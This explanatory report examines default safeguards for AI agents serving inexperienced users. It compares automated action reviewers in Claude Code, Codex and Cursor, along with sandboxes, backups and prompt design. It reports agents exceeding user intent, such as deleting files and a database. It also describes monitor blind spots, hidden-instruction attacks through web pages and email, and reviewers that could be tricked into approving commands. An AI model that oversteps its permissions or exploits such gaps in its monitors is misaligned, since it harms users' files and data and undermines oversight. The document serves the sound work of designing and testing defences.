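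Default settings matter most for people who can't judge the alternatives. An inexperienced user, such as a photographer, is more likely to keep the settings the agent came with, and may assume that the company recommends them. Experienced users, such as an engineer who reads the documentation, can usually work out which settings suit them and change the defaults.

A default protects beginners best when it doesn't depend on judgment they lack. The table shows what different safeguards ask of a user.

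| Safeguard | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Judge each action before it runs |
| Automated review | Nothing, unless the agent can't find a safer way to do something the review blocked |
| Narrow access | Choose folders and accounts when setting up the agent |
| Undo and backups | Notice the damage while a copy still exists |
| Delayed sending | Notice a bad message before the delay ends |
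| Spending limit | Choose an amount, or accept the one provided |

### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions

With automated review, users have the least to do while the agent works. Anthropic introduced Claude Code's version, auto mode, as a research preview in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become their default in most Claude apps, which brings it to many people who don't program.

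Anthropic describes two layers of protection, one for what the agent reads and one for what it does. Together with the rules in Anthropic's documentation, they work as follows:

1. A probe scans web pages, files and other content before the agent reads them. If something looks like a hidden instruction, the probe adds a warning, but the agent still receives the content.
2. Claude Code lets most read-only actions and file edits inside the working folder go ahead without review. It also follows narrow rules that the user has saved, but ignores very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.
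3. A second model, the classifier, makes a quick yes-or-no decision about most other actions. Anthropic instructs it to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the classifier flags an action, it considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step. This clears most false alarms.
5. If it still objects, Claude Code blocks the action and tells the agent why. The agent should then find a safer way to continue, without trying to get around the block.
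6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to showing permission prompts. If the user approves the blocked action, auto mode resumes.

The classifier checks for evidence that the user authorized an action, and a related request isn't enough. For example, asking an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project) doesn't authorize it to delete a batch of them. A user can lift many of the classifier's blocks by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous.

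Some blocks are hard denials, which the user can't lift by approving the action. One covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do this anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This helps people who would say yes to whatever the agent asked.

Users can also set limits in ordinary language, for example by telling the agent to wait for their review. The classifier then blocks actions that would break the limit, but Claude Code doesn't save the limit as a rule. If compaction removes the message from a long conversation, the limit can disappear. Summer Yue believes this happened to her instruction about her inbox. A saved rule would last, but a beginner may not know how to write one.

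Auto mode would probably protect the photographer's archive. When Claude Code itself sends an action to the classifier, it leaves out the agent's explanations. The classifier would receive the request to tidy an archive and the command that permanently deletes a folder, without the explanation "Remove empty folder". It also doesn't get the results of earlier commands, so it might block the deletion even if the folder were empty. The agent could then try `rmdir`, which removes only empty folders.

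The default settings protect inexperienced users less well against bad file edits. Anthropic lets edits inside a project skip the classifier because programmers can review them with version control, software that records every change. Photographers and bookkeepers rarely use version control. Claude Code's rewind function helps only if the user notices that something is wrong.

### How much auto mode catches

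In the experiment with paid testers, automated review stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real agent actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a pull request but never mentioned overwriting the project's shared history. Beginners who don't know the technical terms may word their requests more loosely, which could make this error more common. Anthropic doesn't break the results down by experience.

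The same version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. But when overreach is rare, most blocks can still be false alarms. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions were overreach, auto mode would stop about eight of them at these rates and block about 40 harmless actions, so roughly five in six blocks would be false alarms.

If users were asked to approve every blocked action, beginners would soon learn that blocked actions are usually fine. Auto mode avoids much of this by sending the objection to the agent first. But after repeated blocks it returns to manual approval, which is harder to defend for beginners because they then have to judge the actions that the classifier flagged as suspicious. Ending the task with a plain explanation would probably be safer for them.

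Anthropic later hired the safety organization Apollo Research to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode at first missed 12% of the attacks. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave its classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public.

That 7% covers both the attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and a separate set Anthropic never saw. The new version also improved on the unseen attacks. It caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, though it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use.

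Evidence from real use is encouraging but less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap also appeared at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,600 of the auto mode sessions, and catch all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions contain serious harm, even though auto mode prevented no harm. A difference in flagging could also hide some of auto mode's benefit. To settle this, Anthropic would have to publish how many sessions of each kind took place and how many its systems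 flagged.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells auto mode, although it did hire outside testers. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but the published figures apply only to its coding tool, Claude Code. A classifier that detects a dangerous database command may miss an email addressed to the wrong client.

Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes work, and it acknowledges that someone who already checks every action carefully may be worse off with a classifier. That is probably a minor concern for beginners, who often can't do that. What happens when the classifier misses a harmful action matters more for them.

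### OpenAI's and Cursor's versions

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues give three reasons for it: people turn off protections to avoid prompts, create rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. They attribute the last problem to "lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both".

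Codex runs most actions in a sandbox and reviews only requests to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of those 720 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

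The code editor Cursor has a feature with the same name and has made it the default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a reviewer that can open files before deciding. This matters for commands that run a script stored elsewhere, like the command that players of the browser game missed most often.

The table compares the three designs, using the companies' own figures and OpenAI's documentation.

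| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main information the reviewer gets | User's messages and agent's actions | Also the agent's messages and results of its actions | The action in context, plus any files the reviewer opens |
| Actions blocked | 0.4% of ordinary actions in a test | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Catch rate for overreach | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases | None published |
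| After repeated blocks | Asks the user | Stops the current turn | Not specified |

The catch rates can't be used to rank the products, because each company used its own test cases. The block rates aren't comparable either, since a company that sends only risky requests to its reviewer should expect to block a larger share of them.

A reviewer that never reads the agent's explanations can't be swayed by them, and hidden instructions on a web page can't reach it directly. Showing the reviewer more lets it check facts, such as what a script contains, but also gives an attacker more ways to mislead it. OpenAI's testers found ways to trick its reviewer into approving commands.

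Reviewing only requests to leave the sandbox creates another gap. If the photographer gives Codex the archive as its working folder, the agent could delete pictures there without triggering a review, because the sandbox already lets it change them. Someone still has to set sensible limits for the sandbox, and beginners may need the software to do it for them.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare two of these products. The testers tried 72 attacks, 10 times each, using hidden instructions to try to take over an agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without any review, so the result is almost entirely due to the models, not auto mode.

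The test shows more clearly that review helped Codex. Attacks on its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI has since updated both the model and the reviewer.

### Containment and undo

A limit on what an agent can reach still works when the user and the automated review both miss a mistake. Cowork runs the agent's code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, and the agent can reach local files only in folders that the user has connected.

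These protections don't all apply when Cowork controls the user's computer directly, by clicking and typing on the screen. It can then open, change or delete files outside the connected folders, and its usual prompt before permanent deletions doesn't apply. Cowork still asks before using each application, and Anthropic blocks some applications by default. But someone who approves a file manager may not realize that this gives the agent access to far more than the folders they selected.

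Anthropic also advises Cowork users to create a separate working folder and keep backups. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells people to connect only the folders that a task needs. Such advice helps only those who read and follow it, and Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warns that users may not fully understand how much access they are granting. An agent could instead create the working folder and the backup itself on first use.

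Backups protected users best in the reported incidents. Copies restored all or most of the files that Davidov, Baude and Tassos lost, and none of the three users had to understand the command that caused the loss. The copies helped because the agents hadn't destroyed them too, so automatic backups should be stored where the agent can't change them.

Undo is much less useful for email, and companies differ in how they handle sending:

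- Work, an agent from the French company Mistral AI, asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*.
- ChatGPT offers several permission levels for connected apps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending a message, deleting a file and making a purchase among the actions that may need extra review. The account-wide menu doesn't offer the option to allow everything.
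- Cowork in Auto mode can send an email without asking if the automated check doesn't object. Anthropic recommends switching to manual approval when mistakes would be hard to undo, and gives sending messages and making purchases as examples.

Cowork's default thus relies on beginners to recognize when a task needs a different mode. Anthropic's browser extension relies less on the user's judgment. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the extension asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting authorizations, even on a website where the user has allowed all actions.

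Companies can also narrow access in ways that don't require code. OpenAI's workplace agents need human approval by default for actions that change something, according to the company's *Workspace agents security overview*. The person who builds an agent can also describe a restriction in plain language, such as allowing email only to addresses at one company. The software turns this into a rule for the builder to check, as *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* explains. A similar feature could let the photographer limit an agent to existing clients.

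Neither Anthropic's Cowork guides nor OpenAI's page on app permissions describes a delay before sending or a spending limit. A delay can help only if the user looks at the message before it goes out. Saving a draft is safer for a beginner because nothing is sent if they forget to check, but routine messages also have to wait for the user.

A spending limit protects users even if nobody notices a mistake. It needs to cover total spending as well as each purchase, because an agent with only a $50 limit per purchase could still spend $900 in 20 purchases of $45. With a total limit of $50 a month, the user could lose at most $50 a month, however badly the agent or the user judges a purchase.

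### Prompts written for people who aren't experts

Some decisions still need a person, so the wording of the remaining prompts matters. The best evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues' November 2026 experiment with 80 volunteers. The table includes the two screens between the simplest and the fullest.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
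|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell at each step, but the drop at the last step is the least certain. After adjustment, the fullest screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

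The fullest screen did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each. A single sentence about the combined effect may leave out too much in such cases.

The volunteers came from social media. Hossain and colleagues don't report how much experience the volunteers had with software or agents, so we can't tell from the experiment whether beginners benefit more or less than experts. Unsafe requests were also far more common in the experiment than in everyday use.

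Detailed prompts take effort. Participants rated the fullest screen at 43 on a 100-point workload scale, compared with 27 for the short description. At 33 seconds each, 20 prompts a day would take 11 minutes. That much effort is reasonable for an occasional permanent deletion, but a beginner would probably stop reading the screens if one appeared for every renamed file.

For the photographer, a prompt based on this design might read: "You asked me to tidy the archive. This would permanently delete 12,000 pictures in `photos`. I found no other copy." The software should count the pictures and look for copies itself. If it relied on the agent's account, the prompt could repeat, in clearer language, the claim that the folder was empty.

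Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that recorded what the agent did and traced where each file came from. They also let the monitor block actions without anyone's approval. In tests with two small language models, blocking reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model, and from 58 to 7 with the other. With each model, the agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

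These tests used different cases from the ones people saw, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the tests suggest that software should block clear violations itself and prompt the user only in cases it can't resolve. For a beginner, the prompt should also state what the software couldn't check, such as whether a backup exists.

### What agents offered in April 2026

Most agents have left more of this work to users. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026, mainly through public documentation. Many offered more than one kind of protection.

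| Protection | Systems that offered it (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Limits on files, tools, networks or accounts | 16 |
| Approval while the agent works | 15 |
| Written rules for the agent | 14 |
| Labels for trusted and untrusted data | 0 |
| Automatic checks of actions against the user's request | 0 |

The last row is already out of date. Auto mode was still a research preview in April, and OpenAI released Auto-review near the end of that month. Both compare actions with what the user asked for. This resembles the approach that Wang and colleagues did not find in any deployed system, so the count is better evidence of how quickly agents have changed than of what they offer today.

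The review also found that people without technical skills tend to get the weakest protection. They usually write rules in ordinary language, which the agent itself has to interpret and follow, while developers and administrators can write rules that separate software enforces. The agent may misread or lose an instruction such as "never delete my photos", but software that blocks deletion doesn't rely on the agent to follow the rule.

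Access also tended to grow over time. Each time a user clicks "always allow", the agent can do more, but Wang and colleagues found only two systems with any support for narrowing access. A user who once allowed an agent into a client's folder may not remember this a year later. Beginners need a simple list of what they have allowed and permissions that expire unless renewed.

Some of the systems let the agent do almost anything by default, while others started with tight limits. Wang and colleagues associate open defaults with public incidents, including the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database. But a list of incidents can't show how much safer tight defaults are, and strict limits can frustrate people into turning protections off.

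### Defaults for a beginner's email and file agent

Suppose the photographer wants an agent to answer client email and organize pictures. The table gives one possible set of defaults.

| Activity | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Only one working folder, which the agent helps set up | Incidents support narrow access, but the choice of one folder is a judgment |
| Renaming, moving and editing | No prompt, but the software saves a copy of the folder before each task and keeps it for 30 days | Incidents support separate copies, but 30 days is a judgment |
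| Deleting | Files go to a Trash folder that the agent can't empty | Mostly judgment |
| Email | The agent writes drafts and the user sends them | A small study found that newcomers wanted a preview |
| Spending | Off | Judgment |
| Other actions with outside effects | Automated review, and the task stops after repeated blocks | Coding evidence supports the review, but stopping is a judgment |
| Remaining prompts | The user's request, the exact action and its effect, in plain language | The experiment with 80 volunteers, which didn't test beginners separately |

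These defaults would require few decisions. If the agent moves 150 pictures and answers 12 clients in a day, asking about every change would produce 162 prompts. With these defaults, the photographer would read only the 12 drafts, most of which a professional would want to read anyway.

One layer can also make up for another's failures, which is why users need a backup copy of their files even when the automated reviewer is good. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful changes to files over a long period, and automated review misses 17, the rate in Anthropic's small test. If the photographer can restore the files in 15 of those cases (a number made up for illustration), only two losses are permanent. The backup also protects against changes made by shell commands, which Claude Code's own undo feature can't reverse.

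Copies don't help if the agent reveals private information. Email is especially risky because anyone can send the photographer a message containing hidden instructions. Anthropic points out that such an attack generally requires the agent to read untrusted content and be able to take a harmful action. An email agent can't avoid reading messages from strangers, so the defaults limit what it can do afterward. The automated review should also check web requests, since an agent can leak information through them without sending an email.

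The photographer still has to check the finished work. The agent could make this easier by ending each task with facts that a beginner can understand, such as "4,212 pictures before, 4,212 after". The software should count the files itself. Matching totals wouldn't prove that every picture was in the right place, but it would be obvious if a thousand were missing. No study has tested this kind of summary with beginners.

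Access could widen one activity at a time, when the user asks for it:

- For email, the agent could send routine replies to clients the photographer has named, while messages to anyone else remain drafts.
- For files, the photographer could add a folder for one task, with access ending when the task does.
- For spending, they could set a small monthly total and raise it later.

The software could base these changes on a short, clearly labeled exercise in which the user restores a deleted file and picks out a few bad requests. The number of sessions or past approvals should not trigger them, since both can build up without the user learning to judge risks. Passing the exercise would show that the user understands the controls. It would not show that they would stay alert months later, since people catch more bad requests when they expect them.

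Some protections could stay on even for experts. An automatic copy uses some storage but needs almost no attention from the user, and it would also help a tired engineer who approves the wrong command. Engineers who work only with disposable files could turn it off.
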